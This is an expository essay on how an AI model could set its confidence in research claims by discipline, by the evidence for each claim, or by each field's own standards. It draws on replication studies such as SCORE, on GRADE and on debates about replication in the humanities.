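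The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that Cole's team had dramatised these numbers. In his view, talk of "reversals" and luck added nothing to the correlations, which were respectable for averages of about four reviewers and would have risen with more. He also thought the economics figure was not properly comparable, because the foundation used both a panel and postal reviews for economics, and the experiment left out the panel. These criticisms weaken the claim that funding is a lottery more than the claim that fields are alike, although they also weaken the comparison with economics somewhat.

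Journals provided similar evidence. In a comment printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), Cole cited the editors of *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, who reported that two referees agreed on whether to accept or reject a submission only 10% to 15% of the time. He also cited interviews in which English physicists said the vast majority of papers in the journals they read were poor or unimportant.

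Physics journals nevertheless accept a far larger share of submissions than social science journals do. Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, reports typical acceptance rates of 60% or more in the physical and biological sciences and 20% or less in psychology, sociology, anthropology and political science, and attributes the difference to how much consensus each field has. Cole attributed the difference partly to journal space but mainly to custom, saying that physicists would rather print a useless paper than reject a good one, while social scientists have the opposite preference. Pfeffer cites evidence that shortage of space explains little, since rejection rates hardly changed when submissions rose or fell, but this evidence doesn't rule out Cole's explanation based on custom.

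Newer, much larger studies suggest that Cole overstated his case. Fanelli and Glänzel examined nearly 29,000 papers from early 2012 for signs of consensus, such as shorter articles, newer references and more sources in common. Biology mostly fell between the physical and social sciences, as in the traditional ranking. Evans and colleagues analysed the titles and abstracts of about 168,000 articles in eight disciplines and also found consistent differences between the natural and social sciences, though some disciplines were out of the expected order.

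None of these studies measured whether findings were true. A reviewer can find a proposal dull and still trust its results, and a whole field can agree on a mistake. Even if frontiers do differ between disciplines, Cole's distinction is useful to an assistant because the difference it identifies within each discipline is probably larger than the difference between disciplines. In 2014, for example, astronomers at the South Pole announced that they had detected gravitational waves from just after the big bang, but dust in our own galaxy later turned out to explain much of the signal. The quality of astronomy's textbooks was no reason to believe the announcement. Scientific American's *A Science Breakthrough Too Good to Be True?* opens with this case and warns that the more revolutionary a result looks, the more likely it is to be wrong.

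### Discarded theories and lasting claims

Even a field's core theories can change. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against the idea that a theory's success shows it is at least roughly true. He listed once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including the theories that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light travels as waves through an invisible medium called the ether. Several of the theories came from fields now near the top of the usual ranking, so a field's good reputation doesn't make its theories permanent.

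The ether shows how strong the evidence for a false theory can be. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which assumed an ether, implied that a small round object should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow. This seemed absurd in 1818, but experimenters looked for the spot and found it. Physicists gave up the ether in the early twentieth century but kept the mathematics of the waves.

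Defenders of science often reply to Laudan that the parts of a theory that produced its successes tend to survive, as Fresnel's mathematics did. But *Second level evidence for future-proof science* points out that although a successful prediction shows a theory is at least partly true, often only later research reveals which part the prediction needed. Physicists in 1850 could not easily have said that physics would keep the waves but drop the ether. An assistant should therefore state observations more firmly than the explanations offered for them. That rule would have worked well for LK-99, because other laboratories could reproduce its odd readings even though the material was not a superconductor.

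In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers proposes a way to identify lasting claims without assessing the evidence for them. He would call a claim future-proof if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would describe the claim as a scientific fact. He maintains that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned, despite plenty of opportunity.

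These criteria suit an assistant well because they apply in the same way to every discipline, and an assistant can often learn what specialists agree on even when it cannot judge their data. They also let it speak plainly about settled claims in a field with a poor record. But Vickers's historical claim is hard to check, because nobody surveyed physicists about the ether in 1850. Anyone who says that a discarded theory never had 95% support, or that its supporters were not diverse enough, is partly guessing and could be biased towards the criteria.

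Polling living scientists is difficult too. In June 2023 Vickers and a group of philosophers and social scientists tried it with a ten-second survey. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* reports that they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science has firmly established that a virus causes COVID-19, and that 6,807 answered. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*, 93.2% agreed.

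That is just below Vickers's threshold, even though the claim is about as secure as any in medicine. The survey went to scientists in general, while Vickers's criteria concern the relevant specialists, so the result does not refute the criteria. It does show that an assistant could reject a settled claim by polling the wrong group. Linköping University (2025) reports that by January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, but the organisers had not found permanent funding. For most claims, an assistant must still estimate agreement from textbooks, reviews and statements by scientific bodies.

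### How GRADE rates medical evidence

Most claims that people ask about are neither settled nor brand new. For these, medicine already has a working system for rating evidence claim by claim. It is called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, and the World Health Organization and many other bodies use it when they write guidelines. A panel works through these steps:

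1. It states the question precisely, including the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. Deaths and side effects are separate outcomes, and each gets its own rating.
2. It gathers all the relevant studies for each outcome, not just the best-known one.
3. It sets a starting level. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low".
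4. It lowers the rating, by one or more levels at a time, for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, for results that conflict, for studies of different patients or treatments from those in question, for estimates too imprecise to be useful, and for signs that negative studies went unpublished.
5. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.
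6. It reports the result as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. The overall rating is normally that of the weakest outcome among those critical to the decision.

The link between smoking and lung cancer shows why the fifth step is needed. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the evidence in humans is observational and starts at "low". But a panel could raise the rating to "high" because heavy smokers have many times the risk of people who never smoked, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes.

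GRADE also keeps strong evidence about one outcome from raising the rating for another. A panel reviewing vitamin D would probably keep a high rating for the finding that supplements barely change how many people get cancer, since the pooled trials gave a narrow range of estimates. It might lower the rating by one level for cancer deaths, because daily doses seemed to help and large, infrequent doses did not.

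None of the steps depends on whether the treatment belongs to cardiology or psychiatry, but the system still uses background knowledge. For example, a panel may suspect unpublished negative trials because it knows that companies paid for most of the small studies on a particular kind of drug. That is information about a group of studies, and a defender of the field-based view could fairly call it a track record.

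An assistant couldn't simply copy GRADE for every subject. Panels spend months on a question, and trained raters can disagree about how serious a flaw is. The four levels are not probabilities, so someone would have to find out how often claims rated "moderate" turn out to be correct before an assistant could convert the rating into a number. And the starting levels make sense for the effects of treatments but not for the existence of a particle or the motives of a government.

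### How testable a claim is, and who wants it to be true

Patrick Brown's scheme in *When Are Scientific Claims Untrustworthy?* is simpler and covers more subjects. He sorts claims by how testable the conclusion is in the real world and how strongly researchers are pulled towards a preferred answer, and he gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Weak pull | Strong pull |
|---|---|---|
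| **Easier to test** | Dissolving salt in water lowers its freezing point | Raising the minimum wage helps poor people |
| **Harder to test** | String theory's extra dimensions exist | Schools should close for a year in a deadly pandemic |

Brown took the idea from Rayner and Sarewitz (2021), two scholars of science and society. In *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World*, they ask why people trust surgeons and pilots but keep arguing about experts on diet or nuclear energy. They answer that surgeons and pilots soon find out when they are wrong. An expert who advises a government may wait years for feedback, and even then other events will have affected the result. Where the stakes are also high and people disagree about values, each side can usually find experts to support it.

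String theory says that matter is made of tiny vibrating strings, and it requires extra dimensions of space curled up too small for present experiments to detect. An assistant that based its confidence on the reputation of physics would be too sure that these strings and dimensions exist. Brown treats the theory as provisional because physicists have to judge it largely on consistency and mathematical elegance. Little outside physics depends on whether the theory is right, so there is fairly little pressure to favor one answer, though a physicist who has spent twenty years on it has a personal reason to hope it is right.

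School closures are hard to judge because nobody can rerun a pandemic with the schools open, and because the people who study closures have a stake in the answer as parents, taxpayers and voters. Asking whether closing schools was right also combines several claims. An assistant could separately estimate how much closures slowed infection and how much learning pupils lost, but it could not give a probability that closing the schools was right without first deciding how many lost months of learning are worth one life saved.

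Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that more research often fails to settle disputes like this because it gives each side more facts. He compares them to the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. An unofficial recount showed that either George W. Bush or Al Gore could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid, so even a perfectly careful count could not determine the winner until someone decided which ballots to accept.

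Sarewitz argues that different disciplines tend to bring different values to a dispute, because each studies some consequences and leaves out others. Specialists in infectious disease count infections, economists count lost earnings and education researchers count lost learning. This complicates the claim-based view, because even when every study is sound, a study's field suggests which consequences it has left out.

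Brown's second question is also risky to answer. Brown observes that in the argument over a 2025 US Department of Energy report on climate change, each side accused the other of letting ideology drive its conclusions and presented its own as plain science. An assistant that estimated how strongly each group of researchers was pulled toward a particular answer could easily repeat the accusations it had read most often. A strong pull also doesn't make a claim false. Tobacco companies had a lot to gain if smoking was harmless, and many campaigners wanted it condemned, but neither fact was evidence about lung cancer. A strong pull is a good reason to examine a study's methods more closely, whichever answer the study favours.

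### Fairness to careful researchers

Some people would object even to accurate field-based defaults. A social psychologist who recruits thousands of participants, publishes her plan in advance and shares her data has done nothing to deserve the doubts that other people's small studies created. A careless physicist would benefit from the trust that careful colleagues earned.

A similar worry about statistics arises in law. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, but most people think a court would be wrong to make a spectator pay on that basis alone. Such a ruling would treat those who bought tickets exactly like those who didn't.

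Defenders of the field-based view reply that predicting whether a finding will hold up is different from ruling against a researcher. A court needs evidence about a person's own conduct because ruling against them takes something away from them. An assistant that gives a new finding even odds is only telling a reader what to expect, without accusing anyone. Bird's imaginary Professor S shows that a researcher can do everything right and still see many of her findings fail. Readers also have an interest in knowing the relevant failure rate. Someone deciding whether to change a child's medication would want to know it, even if sharing it seemed discourteous to the researchers.

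This reply is sound, but a forecast can have the same effects as a verdict when enough people act on it. Pfeffer describes research from the 1970s in which physical science departments received much more money than social science departments, even after allowing for their size and quality. In fields with less consensus, grants also depended more on whether an applicant's university had someone on the advisory board. An assistant that repeated a low opinion of a discipline to millions of people could add to such disadvantages, including for the discipline's careful researchers.

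The best way to reduce the unfairness and improve accuracy is for the assistant to raise its confidence quickly when it learns that a study was done well. The psychologist's large sample and advance plan should count for a great deal as soon as the assistant knows about them. Until then, it can say that many experiments of this kind have failed to replicate and that it hasn't seen the details of this one. That is fairer to her and more informative to the reader than "this is probably false".

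Among the test claims, the claim-based view works best for LK-99, where one team had made an extraordinary claim that nobody else had confirmed, and for the Stroop effect, which countless repetitions support whatever psychology's reputation. The Higgs boson passes the same tests easily. For vitamin D, an assistant following this view would consult the large trials and rate cancer cases and cancer deaths separately. It could not assess the unrepeated psychology experiment until someone had looked at the study. On the minimum wage, it helps to separate the size of the job losses, which economists can test, from whether the policy is a good one, but that doesn't settle which statistical design to trust. On the First World War, an assistant can be nearly certain of what the documents record, but the evidence for "main responsibility" is harder to rate because historians disagree about what would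 count as evidence for it.

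## The case for following each discipline's own standards

Historians can disagree about Germany's responsibility for the war without any of them being mistaken. Defenders of the standards-based view think the other two views overlook this. Under both of those views, an assistant should look for a probability, and they differ only over where to get it. But a probability makes sense only for a claim that is true or false, and scholars also produce other kinds of work. In the strongest form of the standards-based view, an assistant should work out what kind of claim a specialist is making, then report how well it meets the tests that specialists use for claims of that kind. The assistant doesn't have to believe whatever the discipline's members believe.

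### What specialists assert

Physicists often state a measurement and express their doubt as a margin of error. The Higgs boson is about 133.4 times as heavy as a proton, with an uncertainty of about 0.1%. Physicists are nearly certain that the ratio lies between 133 and 134, but if someone asked whether it is exactly 133.4, the correct answer, "almost certainly not", would sound like doubt about the physics. Margins of error can also be too narrow. Careful laboratories have published values for the gravitational constant that differ by more than their stated errors allow, and a good answer about that number would mention the disagreement.

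Much of the evidence in medicine concerns averages, but patients want to know how a treatment will affect them. Suppose large trials show that a drug cuts the share of people who have a heart attack within ten years from 10% to 8%. If the drug never causes heart attacks, then out of every 100 people who take it, 90 would have avoided one without it, 8 have one despite it, and 2 benefit. A doctor might be 99% sure that the drug works, but should tell a patient who asks whether it will save her from a heart attack that the chance is 2%.

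Estimating a policy's effect is a different task from forecasting what will happen, and economists can do one well and the other badly. In January 2009, advisers to Barack Obama forecast that US unemployment would peak at about 8% with their stimulus plan and 9% without it. Unemployment reached 10% that October, but this doesn't show that the stimulus failed, because the recession was already deeper than the advisers knew. When the University of Chicago surveyed leading economists in 2012, about four in five agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment. An assistant shouldn't distrust estimates of a policy's effect just because economists forecast recessions poorly.

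A defender of the claim-based view could accept all of this and still use one confidence scale. Once the assistant states its exact claim (a range, an average, an effect or a forecast), it can give that claim a probability. These examples show that an assistant must be precise, but not that it needs a different scale for each discipline.

Interpretation is the harder case. Literary scholars know that the version of *Hamlet* printed in 1603 is much shorter than the one that followed it, but they have argued for centuries about why Hamlet delays his revenge. A reading that ignores half the play is a poor one, but two good readings can conflict without either being false, so a probability suits them no better than it suits blame for the war.

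### Facts and readings in the same field

De Rijcke and Penders (2018), in *Beyond replicability in the humanities*, use the painting *Sunset at Montmajour* to distinguish two kinds of question. Whether Van Gogh painted it is a question of truth, while the question of its cultural meaning has several valid answers, and scholars learn from the interaction between them.

A portrait in the Mauritshuis, a museum in The Hague, shows how much certainty can vary even for one picture. Experts once took it for an early Rembrandt self-portrait. Then they found a preparatory sketch under the paint, which Rembrandt's known paintings lack, and compared the portrait with a nearly identical one in Nuremberg. As the Mauritshuis explains in *Rembrandt?*, it became clear in 1999 that its portrait was a copy of the Nuremberg one, made in the same period. Experts still don't know who made the copy, though they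 have suggested Gerrit Dou.

An assistant should therefore say firmly that the portrait is a copy and mention Dou only as a possibility. If someone asks what Rembrandt meant by painting himself that way, it should describe more than one reading. A single default level of confidence for art history would not suit all three answers.

### The dispute over replication in the humanities

If scholars in the humanities could replicate one another's work, an assistant might be able to compare their replication record with that of psychologists. The philosopher Rik Peels and the research methods specialist Lex Bouter started a debate about this in 2018. They argued in *The possibility and desirability of replication in the humanities* that such replications are possible and worth doing. They call a study replicable if it is described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. A direct replication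 follows the original method, and a conceptual replication asks the same question in a different way. Either might expose faulty reasoning or turn up forgotten evidence.

Peels and Bouter (2018) accept that a question about cultural meaning may have several valid answers, but deny that this rules out replication. They wanted funders to insist on replicable studies and journals to publish replications whatever the result. The Dutch Research Council was already paying for replications in the social and medical sciences through a programme whose committee Bouter chaired. The council opened the programme to the humanities in 2019, according to *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (2020).

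Holbrook, Penders and de Rijcke replied in *The humanities do not need a replication drive* that much depends on what replication means. If it only means asking the same question again and explaining how one answered it, many studies in the humanities are replicable and few people would object. But Peels and Bouter also made the much stronger claim that replications in the humanities can meet all the criteria used in the sciences. Holbrook and colleagues added that readers of medieval literature need competing interpretations, so agreement isn't always the goal. They feared that a funder that insisted on replicability would cut off most humanities research, including sound work.

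Both sides accept that replication suits some empirical projects, so much of the dispute is about funding policy. An assistant has the narrower problem of how to react when a second scholar disagrees with the first. It should correct the date if the second scholar finds that the first misdated a telegram, but when the two read a poem differently, it may just have another reading to report.

### What the replications found

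Researchers have since tried a few replications. Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025), in *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, repeated the late-1990s study of the two portraits. They first followed the original approach closely, then used newer technical methods and brought the paintings together for a meeting of experts. Both attempts supported the original conclusions. This is encouraging, but the team included Peels and Bouter, and one attribution can't show how often art historians are right.

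The tree rings in the oak panels provided evidence that didn't depend on judgments about Rembrandt's style. *A replication study in dendrochronology* (Domínguez-Delmás, 2025) reports new measurements of the rings, which confirmed that the Nuremberg panel came from the same tree as a panel in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, although the original study contained measurement errors. Tree rings can rule out dates for a painting before the tree was felled, but they can't identify the painter.

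Interpretation proved harder to replicate. Peels, Pear and colleagues (2024), in *Replication in the Humanities in Action*, describe two replications of a chapter by the historian of science John Hedley Brooke. The direct replication covered Brooke's doubts about the Merton thesis, the idea that Puritan values encouraged science in seventeenth-century England. Like most historians, Brooke hadn't set out his method, so the team had to reconstruct it from the text. They couldn't reproduce Brooke's two decades of reading on the subject.

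Another historian, Lotte Mulligan, counted which side early members of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body, had taken in the English Civil War. Of the 162 who had been old enough to take sides, 85 had supported the king and 38 had supported Parliament, the side most Puritans favoured. That looks bad for the Merton thesis, but five of the ten most active members had supported Parliament, which looks better for it. Both counts can be correct, and historians have to judge which matters more.

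Peels and colleagues found that several of Brooke's sources allowed multiple, apparently equally well-supported readings. They also found that some readings failed under scrutiny. An assistant can therefore call an interpretation weak if the sources don't support it, even when it can't say which of the remaining interpretations is correct.

Experts in the humanities can also put numbers on their confidence. Rulkens (2026), in *Rembrandt and Rubens Revisited*, developed a structured meeting in which experts assess a painting while limiting their influence on one another. According to VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026), one such group agreed, with an average certainty of 93.8%, that Rubens had painted part of the altarpiece *Enthroned Madonna*, though they didn't fully agree about which parts. A percentage makes sense here because Rubens either worked on the altarpiece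 or didn't. But it only shows how sure the experts felt, and testing whether they were well calibrated would require many attributions with known answers.

### Replication as a local standard

Even within the sciences, researchers repeat studies for different reasons. *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (Leonelli, 2018) distinguishes six types of research by how much control researchers have and what they expect from repeating a study.

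| Type of research | Example | What researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Computer engineering | The same data give the same results |
| Standardised experiments | Clinical trials | A new run gives the same results |
| Semi-standardised experiments | Experimental psychology, animal research | Differences reveal what affects the result, or different experiments agree |
| Non-standard experiments and rare materials | Archaeology, history | Any skilled specialist would reach similar results |
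| Case descriptions | Medical case reports | Any skilled observer would notice similar patterns |
| Participant observation | Anthropology | Different observers give different accounts |

Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, argues that the standard suited to clinical trials can't be used to judge the quality of every kind of research. Mice respond to small changes in food, bedding and light, so when a repeated mouse experiment gives a different result, it may reveal that one of these matters. An anthropologist who lives in a village for a year can't repeat that year. Instead, anthropologists describe their own circumstances and commitments so that readers can judge how these affected what they saw.

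Guttinger (2020), in *The limits of replicability*, calls this approach the "new localism" and concludes that if direct replication is the wrong standard for a field, even an 80% failure rate might not be a sign of trouble. Assistants should also consider what replication projects leave out. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covered only quantitative papers that drew a statistical inference, so its results don't show how reliable interviews or ethnography are.

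A high rate of failed replications still matters for many of a field's claims. A psychologist who writes that people behave in a certain way is making a claim about more people than those in the experiment. If most such claims fail in new samples, an assistant shouldn't state them firmly, even if failure is normal in that area. It could still report what happened in the original experiment.

Stephan Guttinger also admits that nobody has found a clear boundary between research that should replicate and research that needn't. Several writers have proposed drawing it between living and non-living things, since living things change with experience. But some animal researchers have kept replication as a goal and given up strict standardisation instead. They vary the animals' genes or housing, so that a result is less likely to depend on one laboratory's conditions. In simulations, spreading an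 experiment across several laboratories raised the share of results that replicated from 50% to 80%.

History is just as hard to place. Leonelli put it in the fourth row of the table, but a later chart by Penders, Holbrook and de Rijcke grouped it with participant observation. Peels and colleagues report that Holbrook has since said not all historical studies belong in that group. They also quote two Utrecht historians, Pim Huijnen and Pieter Huistra, who think that no two scholars, "except perhaps identical twins", should be expected to reach the same results, a view Peels and colleagues find rather extreme. An assistant told to follow "history's own standard" would have to choose among these views, and it would do better to ask whether the question concerns a date, a cause or a meaning.

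### When a result replicates but the conclusion is wrong

The odd readings from LK-99 replicated even though it wasn't a superconductor. Leonelli quotes the philosopher John Norton's more general warning that a successful replication may not vindicate an incredible result. Repeating an experiment protects against chance findings, but not against a flaw that both studies share.

Research on the "hot hand" in basketball is a good example. In 1985 three psychologists reported that players who had just made several shots were no more likely than usual to make the next one. Several later studies found much the same. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the usual way of comparing shots was biased.

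The bias appears even with a fair coin. If you flip it three times, six of the eight possible sequences contain a flip that comes straight after a head. Averaged across those six sequences, the share of such flips that are heads is 5/12, or about 42%, not 50%. So in short records of shots, players without a hot hand should on average seem to shoot worse after a success. If players shoot equally well after a success, that is evidence for a hot hand. Researchers had replicated this pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

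An assistant can learn less from a replication that shares the original study's flaws. In the earlier example, a successful replication multiplied the odds that a claim is true by 16. Suppose that a quarter of false findings come from a flaw that the second study repeats, and that these replicate as often as true ones. About 24% of false findings would then replicate, and a successful replication would multiply the odds by only 3.4.

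Leonelli recommends looking for agreement between different methods, because they are less likely to share a flaw. That advice applies to every discipline, and it supports a common standard more than Leonelli's wider argument does.

### How disciplines hedge

An assistant might try to follow a discipline's standards by copying how its specialists write. In *Stance and Engagement*, the linguist Ken Hyland (2005) measured how much specialists' writing differs between disciplines, using 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, with about 1.4 million words in total. The table gives the number of hedges, such as "may" and "possibly", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", per 1,000 words.

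| Discipline | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 |

Marketing researchers hedged about twice as often as physicists. The rest of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers hedge more because they know their evidence is weaker. Biologists hedged almost as much as sociologists, while philosophers used nearly the most hedges and by far the most boosters. Hyland attributes much of the difference to the relationship between writers and readers. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences can take less agreement for granted, so they have to argue more openly and leave room for objections. Scientists can rely more on shared methods and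 keep themselves out of the text.

These counts don't show whether anyone hedged the right claims. A physicist who states a false result without hedging is still wrong, and a marketing researcher who adds "may" to every sentence doesn't help readers find the weak claims. An assistant that copied each discipline's tone would be no more accurate for it, and it could learn to do so from training on millions of papers without anyone intending it. Many readers would then assume that the differences in tone reflected differences in evidence.

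### Can a discipline certify itself?

The most serious objection to the standards-based view is that a discipline with lax standards would always pass its own tests. For decades, forensic dentists told American courts that they could match a bite mark on skin to a suspect's teeth. They had a professional board, examinations and guidelines, so an assistant that followed their standards would have presented the matches as expert findings. DNA evidence later cleared several people whom bite-mark testimony had helped to convict. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that the method lacks a sufficient scientific foundation.

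A defender can reply that specialists may decide which questions to ask, but not whether their methods answer them. Forensic dentists claimed they could identify who had bitten a victim, and outsiders could test that claim with DNA or by giving dentists marks from known teeth. Outsiders can also use tree rings to check some of what art historians say about a painting on a wooden panel. Disciplines have internal critics too, and psychologists led many of the projects that exposed psychology's replication problems.

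This reply saves the view but weakens it. If outside evidence can overrule a discipline's standards, then that evidence, rather than the standards, determines how confident the assistant should be in a factual claim, much as the claim-based view recommends. The standards still help the assistant understand what the claim means and what evidence to look for.

The reply is weaker where no outside test exists. Guttinger says that fields without replication need other "trust-establishing practices", and how well these work is an important open question. Careful notes and candour about one's own position let readers see how an anthropologist reached a conclusion, but they don't show that it is true. Critics of the same school could document their readings thoroughly and still only be agreeing with one another. The assistant can report that agreement and say who belongs to the school and who rejects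 it, without turning the agreement into a probability that the readings are right.

Among the test claims, the standards-based view is most useful for the First World War, where an assistant should state the documented events firmly and present the allocation of blame as a dispute between interpretations. It also helps with vitamin D, where a trial's average doesn't show whether the supplement will help a particular person, and with the minimum wage, where an estimated effect on jobs isn't a forecast of next year's employment. But economists disagree about which statistical designs to trust, so following their standards wouldn't settle the size of that effect. The view adds little for the Higgs boson or the Stroop effect, which pass any reasonable test. For LK-99, applying physicists' standards would have meant waiting for zero resistance and independent confirmation, while copying their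 plain style would have made a false claim sound stronger. The danger of following a discipline's standards is clearest for the unrepeated psychology experiment, because before the recent reforms many psychology journals accepted one significant result as enough to announce a discovery.

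## How far the social sciences differ in replication

Researchers have tested six social sciences by a single procedure, and the differences they found in replication rates are small enough to be due to chance. Earlier evidence came from separate projects. Journals in many fields used to accept one significant result as enough, and psychologists were the first to check on a large scale how often such results hold up. Their 2015 findings helped give psychology a reputation as the weakest social science. Projects in neighbouring fields soon reported higher replication rates, and an assistant that set its default confidence by field could have ranked the fields by these rates.

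### The early projects

In each of these projects, teams repeated published studies and mainly looked for a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

| Project | What the teams repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies published in three journals in 2008 | 36% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 laboratory experiments from two journals, 2011–2014 | 61% |
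| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 social science experiments, 2010–2015 | 62% |
| Experimental philosophy (2018) | 40 studies, mostly surveys of people's intuitions | About 70% |

The projects tested different kinds of work, so the last column is not a reliable ranking of the disciplines. The economists repeated only laboratory experiments, in which volunteers typically play games for real money. Most economists study data on actual wages, prices and firms, so the 61% is a poor guide to research on the minimum wage. Experimental philosophers ask people, for example, whether a company boss harmed the environment on purpose, and such surveys are cheap and easy to repeat.

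The replication teams also differed in their sample sizes. Those who repeated the *Nature* and *Science* experiments recruited, on average, about five times as many participants as the original researchers, so they could detect effects half as large as the original ones. Smaller replications would have missed some of these effects. The economics rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 experiments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 83%, so the lower end is about the same as the psychology rate. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) likewise warn against comparing the psychology and economics rates directly, because the projects had different inclusion criteria, periods and sample sizes.

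### How SCORE chose and tested its claims

A fair comparison needs the same procedure in every field. The largest attempt at this is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to find out whether people and software can give research claims reliable confidence scores, which is close to what an assistant has to do. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

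The researchers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 well-known journals, balanced by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Each paper had to use real data about people or organisations and report a positive result supported by a statistical test. After that the selection was no longer random, because each paper needed a team with the necessary skills, money and time. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, from which they tested 274 claims. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the finished ones.

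The teams used the original materials where they could get them. Before starting, they sent their designs to independent reviewers and to at least one original author, if any agreed to take part, and then registered the plan publicly. They collected new data for 98 papers and, for the other 66, found existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as another survey.

The replications were large enough to have a median power of 99.6%, so a typical one was almost certain to detect an effect as big as the original. Most of the effects were much smaller, however, and the replications were less likely to detect those.

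### About half of the papers replicated

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). The count is fractional because some papers had several claims tested, and a paper with two successes out of three counts as two-thirds. Counting every claim separately gives 151 of 274, or 55.1%. In the other papers, most replications found no significant effect, but about 10% of the total found a significant effect in a different direction or pattern from the original.

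The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%. Four out of five papers had a smaller effect in the replication.

Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams tested only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by luck. But this choice excluded few results, since about 90% of the claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. Researchers and journals had probably done most of the selecting before SCORE began.

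Some of the failed replications may have missed real but very small effects. The median replication had 545 observations, and a study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. An assistant should therefore doubt the reported size of a new effect more than its existence. It is often better to say that the effect may be real but is probably smaller than reported than to say that it probably isn't real.

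### Six disciplines side by side

The table shows the results by discipline. Psychology here includes health research, economics includes finance, sociology includes criminology, and political science includes public administration. The last two columns give median correlations for the papers where the researchers could calculate them.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Replicated | Share | Original effect | Replication effect |
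|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 8.2 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 7.8 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 9.2 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 28.4 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 17.0 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 10.2 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Economics had the lowest replication rate of the six disciplines, and psychology's was almost exactly average. Economics had ranked above psychology in the earlier projects, but the new order is no more reliable than the old one. The differences between the six rates were not statistically significant (P = 0.76). If all six disciplines had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. Counting claims instead of papers widens the range to between 45.5% and 71.4%, but the differences are still not significant (P = 0.13).

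Education has the highest replication rate, but that rate is based on 13 papers. If two more of them had failed to replicate, the rate would have been 48%, just below psychology's. The rates for psychology, business and economics, the three disciplines with more than 20 papers each, are within seven percentage points of one another.

The disciplines may still differ in reliability. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines the SCORE results, gives 95% confidence intervals of 28% to 64% for economics and 32% to 86% for education. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point lead for economics to a 53-point lead for education. If the true gap were the 21 points in the table, samples of 24 and 13 papers would produce a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need around 90 papers from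 each discipline to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

An assistant still needs a default until better data are available. Partial pooling, with the weight of 20 claims used earlier, would lower the estimate for education to about 55% and raise the one for economics to about 46%. These estimates are probably still too far apart, because the six records differ no more than chance would predict. The even odds suggested earlier for the unrepeated psychology experiment would suit a similar experiment in business or political science nearly as well.

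Ranking the disciplines by effect size would give a different order. Economics had the lowest replication rate but the largest median effect in the replications, at 0.13. Sociology had a higher rate but a median effect of only 0.03. One likely reason is that sociologists often use surveys of many thousands of people, in which even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The procedure also differed somewhat between disciplines, because SCORE's teams mostly used existing data for sociology and education but collected new data for business and psychology.

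### Thirteen ways to count a success

The result also depends on how replication success is measured. The SCORE researchers applied 13 measures and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. That 46-percentage-point range is more than twice the gap between education and economics.

The most generous measure pools the original and new data and tests whether the combined effect is significant. This favors the original claim, since every original study was positive. The strictest measure tests whether the original effect falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A study can fail this test even if the replication finds a clear effect, because that effect may be much smaller or larger than the original. Under another measure, called "small telescopes", a paper fails only if the new data show that the effect is too small for the original study to have had even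 a one in three chance of detecting it. About 69% of papers passed this test.

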